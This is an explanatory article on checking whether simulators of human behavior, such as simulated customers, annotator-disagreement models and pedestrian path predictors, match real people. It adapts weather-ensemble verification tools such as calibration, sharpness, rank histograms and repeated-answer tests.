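# Verifying probabilistic simulators of human behavior used in AI training and evaluation

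## Simulators of human behavior and how weather forecasts are verified

A simulator of human behavior is a model that produces samples or probabilities of what a person would do in a given situation. AI developers use simulators where recruiting real people would cost too much or put someone at risk. A language model can play a customer who wants a refund, so that a company can test its service agent. Another model can estimate how a group of readers would split on whether a reply is sarcastic, and a model aboard a delivery robot can predict where the person ahead might walk next.

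Verifying a simulator means checking its output against what real people did. This is hard because a good simulator returns many possible behaviors with their probabilities, while the record of a situation usually contains only one thing that one person did. Weather forecasters faced the same problem in the 1980s and 1990s, when they began to run many simulated futures for each day but had only one actual outcome to compare them with. Their tools are the natural starting point for checking simulators of people.

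### Customers, annotators and pedestrians

For every simulator, a *case* is one situation together with the information the simulator receives about it, and the *outcome* is what the real person did in that case.

In *T1-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents, a language model plays the customer. It receives a written policy on how to behave, a goal and the conversation so far, then writes the customer's next message. Under the policy, the model should write short, natural messages, including requests for clarification and changes of mind, and must not sound like an assistant. It should also keep its requests within what the agent's tools can handle and try to finish the task efficiently. These last two rules simplify the test, but they presumably remove some real customer behavior, such as rambling and asking for things the company cannot do.

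The agent's grade then depends on how it handles this customer. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, a suite from March 2026, grades its customer-support tasks by whether the right changes appear in a simulated company database, such as a frozen card or an opened dispute. The suite's voice tests add callers who interrupt and push ahead when the agent hesitates. A developer can set each caller's patience to any level, but how many callers should be impatient is an empirical question.

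Developers also train assistants with simulated users. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes UserRL, a set of practice environments in which an assistant talks to simulated users about tasks such as planning a trip or clarifying a vague request, and learns from the rewards it collects. The assistant adapts to whatever habits the simulated users have.

The second kind of simulator stands in for annotators, the people who label data for AI developers. Developers have often reduced several people's labels to one and discarded the disagreement. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, ran a competition that preserves it. In one item, you walk into the room, Steve says "hi!", and you answer "hi". Four annotators rated the sarcasm of that answer on a scale from 1 to 6 and gave it 1, 3, 1 and 2. A competing model sees the item and has to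 return a probability for every rating. The target is 50% on rating 1, 25% each on 2 and 3, and 0% on the rest. Four ratings are a small sample of what people think, but most simulators of people have only one response per case to learn from.

A companion task is to predict how a particular annotator would label the item. The system in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) shows a language model that annotator's earlier labels, optionally with demographic details, and combines the individual predictions into a distribution for the group. A developer can use such distributions as training targets in place of a single "correct" label, or grade a model on whether it identifies the items people disagree on.

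Path predictors work on a scale of seconds. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (Liu and Olaverri-Monreal, 2026) describes a predictor meant for delivery robots and small modular buses. It takes eight positions recorded over 3.2 seconds of walking and returns a distribution over paths for the next 4.8 seconds. The researchers draw 20 possible paths from this distribution for each test. In use, the robot plans its route around the predicted paths. The same kind of model can also control the pedestrians in a simulated street where developers test driving software.

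Planners differ in how they use the alternatives. In *Safe and Efficient Navigation Considering Texting Pedestrians via Attention-Aware Cost-map Tuning* (2026), the predictor produces six weighted possibilities for the next four seconds, and the robot's planner keeps only the most probable one. If the top two had weights of 35% and 30%, the planner would ignore the second.

### Why the target is a distribution

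Some users leave half of a request unstated, while others spell out every constraint (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*). The same person also behaves differently from one occasion to the next. For example, a customer who accepts a refusal on Monday may argue about one on Friday.

Even if people were perfectly consistent, a good simulator would still need to give a range of outcomes, because its input omits some of what determines their behavior. For example, a path predictor receives a few seconds of a pedestrian's movement but not their destination, so two cases with identical inputs can end differently. Part of the spread in the simulator's output therefore reflects missing information, and a simulator with more information about each person could justifiably give narrower predictions.

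Human behavior often has several *modes*, which are distinct kinds of behavior with appreciable probability. For another item in the data of Leonardelli and colleagues, four annotators rated how close the questions "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" are to being paraphrases, on a scale from −5 to 5. They answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. The mean is 1.25, more than two points from any annotator's answer. This item seems to have two modes, rating the questions as much the same and rating them as different. A pedestrian's behavior at a corner also has at least two modes, such as turning left and going straight, and the average of those two is a diagonal path that hardly anyone takes.

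Researchers in motion prediction call a predictor *multimodal* when it covers several modes, and this is the sense that matters for simulators of behavior. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026), for instance, gives each road user a set of possible paths, each with a confidence score. Elsewhere in AI, the word usually describes a system that combines text, images and sound. Both senses appear in pedestrian prediction, where *Three-Step Hierarchical Transformer for Multi-Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses "modalities" for kinds of input such as body pose and velocity.

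### Realistic samples from an unrealistic distribution

A simulator can pass every inspection of its individual samples and still be badly wrong. Suppose a company refuses refunds to a large number of customers, who react in the proportions below, and suppose its service agent handles the three reactions with very different success. The company tests the agent on simulated customers who always accept the refusal. (The numbers are invented.)

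| Reaction to the refusal | Real customers | Simulated customers | Agent handles it well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts | 60% | 100% | 95% |
| Argues | 25% | 0% | 60% |
| Leaves the conversation | 15% | 0% | 20% |

The test gives a success rate of 95%, but the rate with real customers is 0.60 × 95 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.15 × 20, or 75%. The simulation is wrong because no simulated customer ever argues or leaves. A judge who reads the conversations one at a time cannot detect this from any single conversation, because most real customers do behave like the simulated ones, and the wording may be flawless. Comparing each simulated conversation with a real one in which the customer accepts would not help either.

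Mehri and colleagues make the same distinction between producing replies that resemble a human's and covering the range of human behavior. Developers have mostly trained simulators to produce humanlike replies. A simulator can fail to match the range of human behavior by leaving out things that real users do, or by doing things that they rarely do. Reading samples carefully can't reveal the omissions, though it may catch a bizarre invented behavior.

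### How forecasters came to check many futures against one day

For decades a weather forecast was a single computer run that started from forecasters' best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and calculated forward. Palmer (2018), in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, a memoir of work at the UK's Met Office and at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), explains that a single run was not enough because small errors in the starting state grow, at a rate that depends on the weather itself. A model that does well on average can fail completely on a particular day, as happened with the storm that struck southern England in October 1987.

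Some meteorologists hoped to fix this by predicting how reliable each day's forecast would be. Palmer thought this had limited value, because a forecast can warn of a storm only if it includes the storm as a possible outcome. Telling people that the forecast of a fairly quiet day was unreliable would not have warned them that hurricane-force gusts were possible.

Forecasters do this with an *ensemble*. They run the model many times from slightly different starting states, often with random variations in the model too, and each run is one member. If 10 of 50 members contain a storm, the estimated probability is 20%. Averaging the members into one forecast would reduce the typical error but smooth away the extreme events that users most need to hear about, much as averaging the answers about aliens produces a rating that no annotator held.

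Palmer believes that the first real-time system of this sort, based on numerical models of the atmosphere, was the Met Office's monthly forecast of November 1985, which used seven runs started 12 hours apart. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, date the routine use of ensembles to 1992, at ECMWF and its American counterpart. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble now has 51 members and forecasts up to 15 days ahead. Since July 2025, ECMWF has also run a machine-learned ensemble of the same size.

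Ensembles required a new way to check forecasts. Smith and Hansen (2004), in *Extending the Limits of Ensemble Forecast Verification with the Minimum Spanning Tree*, write that the basic difficulty is that the forecast is a sample from a distribution while the truth is a single state, and tomorrow's forecast will have a different distribution. The solution was to treat the real weather as one more member. Talagrand, Candille and Descamps (2007), in *On Some Aspects of Validation of Probabilistic Prediction*, state the hypothesis under test, which is that the N members and the real weather are N + 1 independent draws from the same distribution. If that holds, then over many days the real value should fall at each position in the ordering of the members equally often. *Rank histograms* show how often it falls at each position.

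*A method of producing and evaluating probabilistic forecasts from ensemble model integrations* (Anderson, 1996) gives an early account of the method and uses it to show that a climate model produced too little variability in the upper atmosphere. By then, the British, European and American forecasting centers were already drawing such charts, which they called Talagrand diagrams. *Evaluation of probabilistic prediction systems* (Talagrand, Vautard and Strauss, 1997), presented at an ECMWF workshop, discusses forecast evaluation more broadly.

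The N + 1 argument also applies to a simulator of human behavior if K samples from the simulator for the same case replace the ensemble members and what the person did replaces the observed weather. The method is easier to apply to weather data, however. Kocsis and Baran could check wind forecasts at 9,246 stations over 153 days, and wind speeds have a natural order from low to high, which conversations lack.

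### Calibration and sharpness

The probabilities that a simulator assigns to the possible outcomes of a case are its *predictive distribution*. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) defines *calibration* as agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given probability p occur with relative frequency p over many cases. If a simulator gives each of 200 customers a 30% chance of hanging up, about 60 of them should hang up. *Verification* (Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, 2017) gives an equivalent definition for samples, in which the real outcome is indistinguishable from a random draw from the predictive distribution. Both definitions describe a collection of cases, so one customer hanging up is very weak evidence of whether a simulator is calibrated.

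Probabilistic models are often miscalibrated because their samples have the wrong spread. With *underdispersion*, the samples are too alike, and real outcomes fall outside their range too often. The simulated customers who always accept a refusal are an extreme example. *Overdispersion* is the reverse. The same system can have both problems. Leutbecher's *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems* describes a comparison of the Canadian, American and European ensembles in the early summer of 2002, in which all three spread too widely in the first days of the forecast and too little later on. Underdispersion has been the more persistent problem. In early ECMWF experiments, the small random disturbances meant to grow into different futures died out in the model, and Palmer writes that the problem has persisted in ensemble forecasting ever since.

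Correct spread does not guarantee correct modes. For example, a predictor whose paths fan out evenly across a street corner may match the overall width of pedestrians' actual paths but still place many of its own where nobody walks.

*Sharpness* is how concentrated a predictive distribution is, regardless of the outcome. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) combined sharpness with calibration in a principle that forecasters still follow, which is to aim for "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration". The calibration condition matters because a simulator can be as sharp as possible just by predicting one behavior with certainty, even though that prediction will usually be wrong.

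Calibration alone is nearly as easy to achieve. In the refused-refund example, suppose half the customers are calling for the first time and 90% of them accept, while the other half have called before and 30% of them accept. A simulator that gives everyone a 60% chance of accepting is calibrated, because 60% of all customers do accept. It uses the *baseline distribution*, the overall frequencies of outcomes, which meteorologists call climatology. A simulator that gives first-time callers a 90% chance and repeat callers a 30% chance is also calibrated, and it is sharper for both groups.

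Gneiting and colleagues give a numerical version with 10,000 simulated cases. Each case has its own number μ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is μ plus random noise, also of variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and predicts a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. A climatological forecaster ignores μ and always predicts a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, since the two variances add. The standard check of calibration, the continuous counterpart of a rank histogram, was essentially flat for both. But the interval that should contain 90% of outcomes is about 3.3 units wide for the ideal forecaster and 4.7 for the climatological one, and only the ideal forecaster gives any information about the individual case.

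The three statisticians also conjectured that the sharpest of the well-calibrated forecasters is the ideal forecaster, who predicts the true distribution every time. They deliberately stated this loosely, and their examples show that it fails if "well-calibrated" means only one of the weaker kinds of calibration. The principle is still useful as practical advice without the conjecture. A company that wants to know how its agent copes with repeat callers learns little from a simulator that gets only the overall mix of responses right, because its simulated repeat callers would accept a refusal 60% of the time, twice as often as real ones.

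## What one observed outcome per case can reveal

If a simulator predicts a 30% chance that a customer will hang up and the customer does, the true probability could still have been 5% or 95%. A single outcome refutes a simulator outright only if the simulator gave that outcome a probability of zero.

It is not obvious what one customer's true probability means. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out that when a predictor has only a few facts about each person, the probability can mean the frequency of the outcome among people who share those facts. When a predictor has each person's entire browsing history, no two people share a history, so there is no group in which to measure a frequency. Each person might still have a probability of their own. But with one outcome per person, nobody can tell whether those probabilities are fractions like 30% or are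 all 0 or 1 because something the predictor never receives determines each person's behavior in advance.

Testers can learn more by pooling cases. If the simulator in the earlier example is right to give each of 200 customers a 30% chance of hanging up, the number who hang up will fall between 47 and 73 (23.5% to 36.5%) about 95% of the time. A count of 90 would be strong evidence against the simulator. With 2,000 customers, the range narrows to between 28% and 32%.

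Pooling checks only the average probability. About 30% of customers would hang up if each had a 30% chance of doing so, but also if 30% were certain to hang up and the rest were certain not to. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) defines a calibrated predictor as one that sorts cases into groups and gives every case the average of the true probabilities in its group. Such a predictor might give a coin a 50% chance of heads because the coin is fair, or because it cannot distinguish coins biased toward heads from coins biased toward tails. The definition allows groups of any size. At the extreme, a predictor can put everyone in one group and give each person the baseline distribution.

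### Why accuracy is a poor substitute

Much work on simulating people reports accuracy instead of assessing the simulator's distribution. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the simulator's most probable answer matches the recorded one. *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (Wang, Chen and Wen, 2026) shows how this can go wrong by comparing a perfect simulator with a *point mass*, a distribution that puts all its probability on one outcome. The earlier example of refused refunds, where 60% of customers accept, 25% argue and 15% leave, illustrates the argument.

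| What the customer does | Perfect simulator | Always "accepts" | Always "argues" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts (60%) | right | right | wrong |
| Argues (25%) | wrong | wrong | right |
| Leaves (15%) | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy over many cases | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| Distance from the true distribution | 0 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The distance in the last row is the *total variation distance*, the amount of probability that would have to move between outcomes to make the two distributions equal. The perfect simulator and the one that always accepts have the same most probable answer, so they tie in every case, even though the second misplaces 40% of its probability. With K equally likely answers, this hidden error can reach 1 − 1/K. When a customer argues, the simulator that always argues scores higher than the perfect one.

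That reversal matters less than the tie, which remains however many customers are observed. The reversal happens in single cases, and over many customers the simulator that always argues falls far behind.

The problem is worse when the tester has only samples, such as replies from a simulated customer that reports no probabilities. If the tester draws one reply per case and checks it against the record, the perfect simulator matches 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15², or 44.5% of the time, while the simulator that always accepts matches 60% of the time. The worse simulator therefore scores higher on average, and collecting more cases makes it more likely to rank first.

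Experimental results are consistent with this argument. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven language models on four tasks, three drawn from established surveys. Giving the models more facts about each respondent generally raised accuracy, but the gain sometimes came with a worse match to the population's overall distribution of answers. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) reports the opposite trade-off, in which training on large collections of human responses improves the match between distributions but can reduce accuracy on single responses.

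### Borrowing outcomes from similar cases

When each case supplies only one outcome, a tester can borrow outcomes from similar cases. Checking how well this works requires the true distributions, which ordinary datasets do not contain. Wang, Chen and Wen therefore built a dataset called SubjSim. They asked 193 people 30 questions about their background and then 100 questions about their opinions or preferences, which makes 19,300 cases. One question asked what the person most often does in their free time, with the options social entertainment, leisure, self-improvement and exercise. People distributed a fixed number of balls among the options instead of picking one, with 12 balls for a question with four options. The share of balls on each option served as the person's distribution.

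During training, the researchers hid these distributions and showed the model only the option to which the person had given the most balls in each case. They trained on 165 of the people and tested on the other 28, using the same questions for both groups.

Ordinary training on such data pushes a model toward point masses. If the model is flexible enough to treat every training case separately, it reaches the lowest possible loss by giving the recorded answer a probability of 100% each time. The alternative that Wang and colleagues propose, called SALT, changes the target:

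1. It takes all the people who answered the same question and converts their profiles into vectors, so that similar profiles lie close together.
2. For each person, it collects the recorded answers of everyone within a certain radius.
3. It trains the model to reproduce the proportions of those answers. If six of ten neighbors chose exercise and four chose leisure, the target is 60% and 40%.
4. Every 30 training steps it recalculates the radius, using a wider one where the model's current predictions are more spread out.

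The method assumes smoothness, meaning that people with similar profiles have similar distributions. Formally, the total variation distance between two cases' distributions is at most a constant L times the distance between their vectors. Using neighbors within a radius r therefore adds an error of up to L·r, because the neighbors differ slightly from the person. A smaller radius reduces this error but leaves fewer neighbors, which makes the proportions among them noisier. This second error is on the order of √(K′ / (n·r^d)), where n is the number of people who answered the question, K′ is the effective number of options and d is the dimension of the profile space.

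The formal guarantee is weak for data like these. With the best radius, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d+2)), where n is the number of people, and the researchers estimate d at 28. Halving the bound would therefore take about a billion (2³⁰) times as many people. The actual error may fall much faster than the bound, but the evidence that the method works has to come from the experiment.

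| What the model learned from | Total variation distance | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training on these data | 0.575 | 4.28 |
| Each person's own answer | 0.395 | 1.29 |
| Everyone's answers to the question | 0.307 | 0.39 |
| Similar people's answers (SALT) | 0.272 | 0.29 |

Lower is better in both columns. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence becomes very large when a model gives almost no probability to something people do. SALT reduced KL divergence by 77.6% and total variation distance by 31.2% compared with training on each person's own answer. It helped most on questions where people spread their balls widely. Results were mixed on questions with a clear favorite, where SALT did worse by total variation distance.

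The target in the table's third row is the baseline distribution, which pools everyone who answered the question. Using this target alone gives about 90% of SALT's improvement in KL divergence and 72% of its improvement in total variation distance. Using similarity between people helps further, but most of the gain comes from replacing a single answer with some reasonable distribution.

The data also don't match the theory, which treats each recorded answer as a random draw from the person's distribution when it is actually the person's favorite. Suppose each of a person's neighbors puts 7 balls on exercise and 5 on leisure. Every recorded answer is then "exercise", so pooling them gives a target of 100% for exercise, whereas random draws would have given about 58%. Pooled favorites show how people differ from one another but not how much each person wavers.

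The study also didn't observe these people choosing repeatedly. Wang and colleagues had them allocate balls instead, because asking the same question again and again brings in memory, reflection and fatigue. That is a fair reason, but a person who puts 7 of 12 balls on exercise may be reporting a mild preference and still name exercise every time they are asked. SubjSim measures how well a model predicts what people say about their own tendencies, in a group that was mostly young and university-educated.

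### Passing a chosen set of tests

Since a tester can never see the true probabilities, Dwork and colleagues propose a different standard for a predictor. Imagine two piles of records. Both describe real people, but one pile contains what those people did and the other contains outcomes drawn from the predictor's probabilities. The predictor has *outcome indistinguishability* if no test in a chosen set can tell the piles apart. A test here is any procedure that looks at a record and answers 1 or 0. For every test A in the set, the predictor must satisfy

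|P(A = 1 on a real record) − P(A = 1 on a simulated record)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance that the tester picks in advance.

Whether a simulator passes therefore depends on the set of tests. In the earlier example, 90% of first-time callers and 30% of repeat callers accept a refusal, with equal numbers of each. The baseline distribution gives every caller a 60% chance of accepting. A test that outputs 1 whenever a caller accepts does so for 60% of the cases in both piles, so the baseline passes. A test that outputs 1 only when a repeat caller accepts does so for 15% of the real pile and 30% of the simulated one, so the baseline fails at any tolerance below 15 percentage points. The second test requires no extra outcomes, but the tester has to think of separating repeat callers and have a record of who they were.

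Dwork and colleagues also distinguish four levels of access, using the example of a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. The board might see only the patients' files and outcomes. It might also see the program's prediction for each patient, query the program about other patients, or read its code. With access to the predictions, passing the board's tests is roughly equivalent to *multicalibration*, which means being calibrated overall and within each of many subgroups. A company that licenses a simulator is in much the same position, and it can run more demanding tests if it can query the simulator on its own cases.

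They prove that, for the two lower levels of access, a predictor only moderately more complex than the tests can pass all of them, however complicated the real process is. A simulator could therefore pass a long list of simple checks while being far simpler than the people it imitates, which is a reason not to read too much into a pass.

The same limitation applies to text. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that training a language model to predict the next token can produce output that no recurrent neural network up to a certain size can distinguish from the training data over k consecutive tokens. A larger network, or one that reads more tokens, might still find a difference. *Defensive Generation* (2026) gives an efficient procedure for building models that pass a preset collection of tests. The procedure handles outcomes with several categories or several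 numerical parts, which are closer to what simulators of behavior produce.

Testers can choose tests that suit the simulator's intended use. In *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023) build tests from a measure of how bad each decision would be under each possible outcome. If a predictor passes these tests, someone who acts on its probabilities does about as well as they would with any rule from a given set of alternatives. This guarantee is probably more useful than general realism to a company deciding when its agent should offer a voucher.

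Some errors can't be detected by any feasible test on single outcomes. Dwork and colleagues imagine a population in which half the people have probability 1 of the outcome and half have probability 0, and no feasible computation can tell from the available information which half a person belongs to. Predicting 50% for everyone is then wrong about every individual, but no such test can detect the error.

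### What a second answer adds

Two populations answer a yes-or-no question. In the changeable population, everyone says yes with probability 0.5 each time. In the fixed population, half the people always say yes and half always say no. If a tester asks each person once and has no information that separates the two halves of the fixed population, both populations produce about 50% yes, and asking more people would not distinguish them.

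Asking each person a second time distinguishes the two populations. In the changeable population, the pairs yes–yes, yes–no, no–yes and no–no each occur 25% of the time, so the two answers agree in 50% of cases. In the fixed population, they always agree.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with the same structure, in which a model assigns a 50% chance that an X-ray shows a bone in need of a cast. Either the scans are ambiguous, or half are clear cases for a cast and half are clear cases against, and the model does not distinguish them. A second doctor's independent opinion on each scan shows which is the case.

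In real populations, answers usually vary both between people and within the same person. If a share m of all answers is yes, and the probability of saying yes has variance v across people, two independent answers from the same person agree with probability 1 − 2m(1 − m) + 2v. For example, if half the answers are yes and 80% of pairs agree, v is 0.15. The total variance of a single answer is m(1 − m), or 0.25, so 60% of the variance is between people and 40% is within them.

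Pairs also let a tester measure a simulator's error directly. Let p be the simulator's probability of yes for a case and q the true one, and write each answer y as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The squared error on a single answer, (y − p)², averages (q − p)² + q(1 − q), which mixes the simulator's error with the person's randomness. If two answers are independent, the product (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p) averages (q − p)², the square of the simulator's error. For a simulator that always says 50%, the product averages 0 in the changeable population and is always 0.25 in the fixed one, where the simulator is off by 50 percentage points for every person.

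Johnson and colleagues use this product to build confidence intervals for the true probabilities without assuming anything about those probabilities. Barber had shown in 2020 that this is impossible in general with one outcome per case. The estimate is noisy, though. For predictions near 50%, a thousand pairs give a margin of about ±0.016 on the average squared error, so a tester could barely detect a simulator that is typically off by 12 or 13 percentage points.

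A model can also learn to estimate its own error from pairs of answers to the same case. Johnson and colleagues train a model to predict both answers, giving it the first before it predicts the second. They call using the first answer cheating, because an expert who already knew the true probability would not need it. In the fixed population, a first yes should move the model's prediction for the second answer from 50% to 100%, and the size of that jump gives the variance of the true probabilities among cases that the model treats alike. In the changeable population, the prediction should stay at 50%. They prove that being calibrated on pairs is equivalent to *second-order calibration*, in which a predictor gives the correct average for each group of cases and the correct variance around it.

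They tested this on 10,000 small photographs, each labeled by at least 50 people. The models had to predict how the labels for each photograph would split. The better of their two pair-trained models estimated its average squared error at 0.054, and the actual figure was 0.052. A common alternative is to train several networks and estimate their error from how much they disagree. With eight networks, this gave an estimate of 0.014, but their actual error was 0.053. They then made the task harder by scrambling the middle of each image and adding extra classes. The eight networks' error rose to 0.148, but the estimate stayed at 0.014. The pair-trained model's estimate rose to 0.153, close to its actual error of 0.150. So several simulators that agree with each other may share the same mistake.

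Two answers per person give the variance of people's probabilities but not the whole distribution. An agreement rate of 80% could mean that half of the people say yes about 89% of the time and half about 11% of the time. It could also mean that 60% of people never change their answer, split evenly between yes and no, while the other 40% are equally likely to say either each time. Three answers per person would not distinguish these populations, because all three agree 70% of the time in both. With four answers, all agree 62% of the time in the first population and 65% in the second.

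Ahdritz and colleagues generalize this. They call a predictor higher-order calibrated if it returns the right mixture of distributions for each group of cases, and show that for yes-or-no outcomes, k answers per case are enough to recover the first k moments of that mixture (the mean, then the variance and so on). In their own experiment on the same photographs, estimates of how much annotators truly disagreed kept improving as the number of labels per image rose above two.

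The number of cases their method needs grows roughly as the number of possible outcomes raised to the power k, so a tester of conversations would first have to reduce each reply to a few categories, such as accepting, arguing and leaving. *The Minimax Rate of Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) presents an estimator that reduces the data needed to check yes-or-no predictions. Halving the uncertainty about second-order calibration error takes about four times as much data with this estimator, compared with sixteen times for the usual approach of sorting predictions into bins.

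A developer cannot avoid collecting two outcomes per case by training a pair-predicting model on single outcomes. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025), which extends the pair method to numerical outcomes, proves that such a model can estimate only the total uncertainty. It cannot separate the uncertainty due to what the model has not learned from the variation in the outcomes themselves.

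### The same person again, or someone else

It matters who gives the second answer. Two different people picked at random agree half the time in the changeable population and half the time in the fixed one, so pairs of that kind cannot tell the populations apart. Several annotators' labels on one item show how opinion on the item varies across people, but not whether each annotator would give the same label next week. (How many annotators an item needs is a separate question, which comes up later with models of disagreement.)

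The calculations for asking the same person twice assume that the two answers are independent. But someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which makes a changeable person look fixed. Waiting longer makes people less likely to remember their first answer, but gives them more time to change their minds. An exact repeat may be impossible for behavior such as a customer's reaction to a refusal, since the customer has now experienced the first refusal.

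Researchers who collect repeated answers often judge a simulator's accuracy against how consistently people repeat their own answers. *Mind the Gaps* describes simulated respondents that matched people's answers about 85% as often as people matched their own answers two weeks later. This comparison makes raw accuracy easier to interpret, but self-consistency is not the maximum a simulator can score. If a person's responses on each occasion are independent, and they accept 60% of the time, argue 25% and leave 15%, they would match their own earlier response 44.5% of the time. A simulator that always predicted acceptance would match their response 60% of the time, which is 135% of the supposed maximum.

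Whether a simulator needs to get within-person variation right depends on its use. For a survey that asks each person once, the overall mix of answers may be enough. But if a service agent makes the same offer twice to every customer, 75% of customers in the changeable population will accept at least once, compared with 50% in the fixed population. A simulator that draws each answer independently, with a 50% chance of acceptance, is right about single offers in both populations, but it overstates the gain from a second offer in the fixed population by 25 percentage points.

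## Rank histograms and tests of spread

A tester can use a rank histogram to check whether a simulator's samples vary by the right amount, even with only one outcome per case. The histogram compares each outcome only with the simulator's samples for the same case, so cases with very different predictive distributions can go into one chart. The method needs only samples from the simulator, so it works for simulated customers that don't output probabilities.

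### Building the chart

The outcome has to be a number, such as how many messages a customer sends before giving up. (Whole conversations need an extra step, which comes later.) The tester then follows five steps:

1. Draw K samples from the simulator for each case, using only information from before the outcome.
2. Put the real outcome among the samples and sort all K + 1 values from lowest to highest.
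3. Record the rank of the real outcome, from 1 to K + 1.
4. If the outcome equals one or more samples, pick its rank at random from the tied positions.
5. Count how often each rank occurs over all cases and plot the counts.

Suppose ten simulated customers send 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9 messages, and the real customer sends 4. Three samples are lower and three are equal, so the real customer's rank could be 4, 5, 6 or 7, and the tester picks one of these with equal probability. Always taking the lowest rank would skew the histogram toward low ranks even for a perfect simulator.

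The samples should come from separate runs with the settings that the developer will use. Ten replies that a language model lists in a single answer are not independent draws, and they may differ from one another more than replies from ten separate runs would.

### Why the ranks should be uniform

As with weather ensembles, the K samples of a correct simulator and the real outcome are K + 1 independent draws from the same distribution. They are therefore *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping any two leaves their joint probability unchanged. Exactly one of the K + 1 values has each rank r, and each value is equally likely to be the one that does, so the real outcome has rank r with probability 1/(K + 1). This is true whatever the shape of the distribution in each case, so the tester can pool ranks across cases.

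*Learning Probabilistic Filters with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) proves the same result for any single number calculated from the outcome, provided that ties are broken at random. A tester can therefore make separate charts for the number of messages, their average length and the time until the customer leaves, and a correct simulator should pass all of them.

When the simulator reports a full distribution, the tester can skip the sampling. Let F(y) be the simulator's probability of an outcome at or below y. The *probability integral transform*, or PIT, is the value of F at the real outcome. As K grows, the share of samples below the real outcome, which sets its position in the rank histogram, approaches the PIT. If the simulator's distribution is correct and continuous, the PIT is uniform between 0 and 1. For example, F(y) is at most 0.3 exactly when y is in the lowest 30% of the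 distribution, which happens 30% of the time.

Ratings and counts are discrete, so they need a randomized version of the probability integral transform, which Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen also give. If a simulator puts 20% on ratings below 3 and 30% on a rating of 3, and the person answers 3, the tester picks a number at random between 0.20 and 0.50. When the simulator produces samples instead of probabilities, the tester breaks ties between the samples and the person's answer at random. For yes-or-no outcomes, the reliability diagrams described later are more direct than a histogram.

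### Reading the shape

A correct simulator gives a flat chart, apart from random variation. Underdispersion makes the chart U-shaped, because too many real outcomes rank near the bottom or the top. Overdispersion makes it domed, because too many rank near the middle. A slope indicates bias. For example, when the simulator's values are generally too high, real outcomes get low ranks and the bars are tallest on the left.

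The table below gives the expected percentages when outcomes are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the tester draws very many samples. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen use the last two simulators in their illustration.

| Simulator | Lowest tenth | Middle two tenths | Highest tenth | Shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean 0, SD 1 | 10.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | flat |
| Mean 0, SD 0.5 | 26.1% | 10.1% | 26.1% | U |
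| Mean 0, SD 2 | 0.5% | 38.8% | 0.5% | dome |
| Mean 0.5, SD 1 | 21.7% | 17.7% | 3.7% | slope |

The second row is easy to check. Ten percent of a normal distribution lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below its mean, so the lowest tenth of this simulator's samples lies below −0.64. Real outcomes have twice the standard deviation, so 26.1% of them are below −0.64. The same share is above +0.64, so about 52% of outcomes fall in the lowest and highest tenths, where 20% should.

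With few samples, a simpler test is to count the outcomes that fall outside their range. A calibrated simulator's K samples should enclose (K − 1)/(K + 1) of the outcomes, the figure Kocsis and Baran use for weather ensembles. For K = 10, that leaves 18% outside, compared with about 46% for the simulator with half the correct standard deviation.

### Comparing spread with error

Forecasters also check spread with a single number. Suppose that in some case the outcome y and the K samples are independent draws from a distribution with variance σ². The mean of the samples, the *ensemble mean*, is itself random and has variance σ²/K. The difference between y and the ensemble mean averages zero, and its variance is the sum of the two variances:

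expected squared error = σ² + σ²/K = (1 + 1/K) σ²

The variance of the samples, calculated with a divisor of K − 1, averages σ². So over many cases the mean squared error of the ensemble mean should equal (1 + 1/K) times the mean ensemble variance. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, note that exchangeability is enough for this result.

The *spread-error ratio* is √((1 + 1/K)V/E), where V is the average ensemble variance and E is the mean squared error of the ensemble mean. It should be 1, and a lower value suggests underdispersion. For the simulator with half the correct standard deviation and K = 10, V is 0.25 and the expected value of E is 1 + 0.25/10 = 1.025. The ratio is therefore √(1.1 × 0.25/1.025), or about 0.52. Leaving out the factor of 1.1 would give 0.49, and the omission matters more when K is smaller.

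Modern weather ensembles come much closer to 1. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) report an average ratio of 1.03 one day ahead and 0.93 ten days ahead for their machine-learned system. They found that the operational ECMWF ensemble was overdispersed at one day, with a ratio of 1.24.

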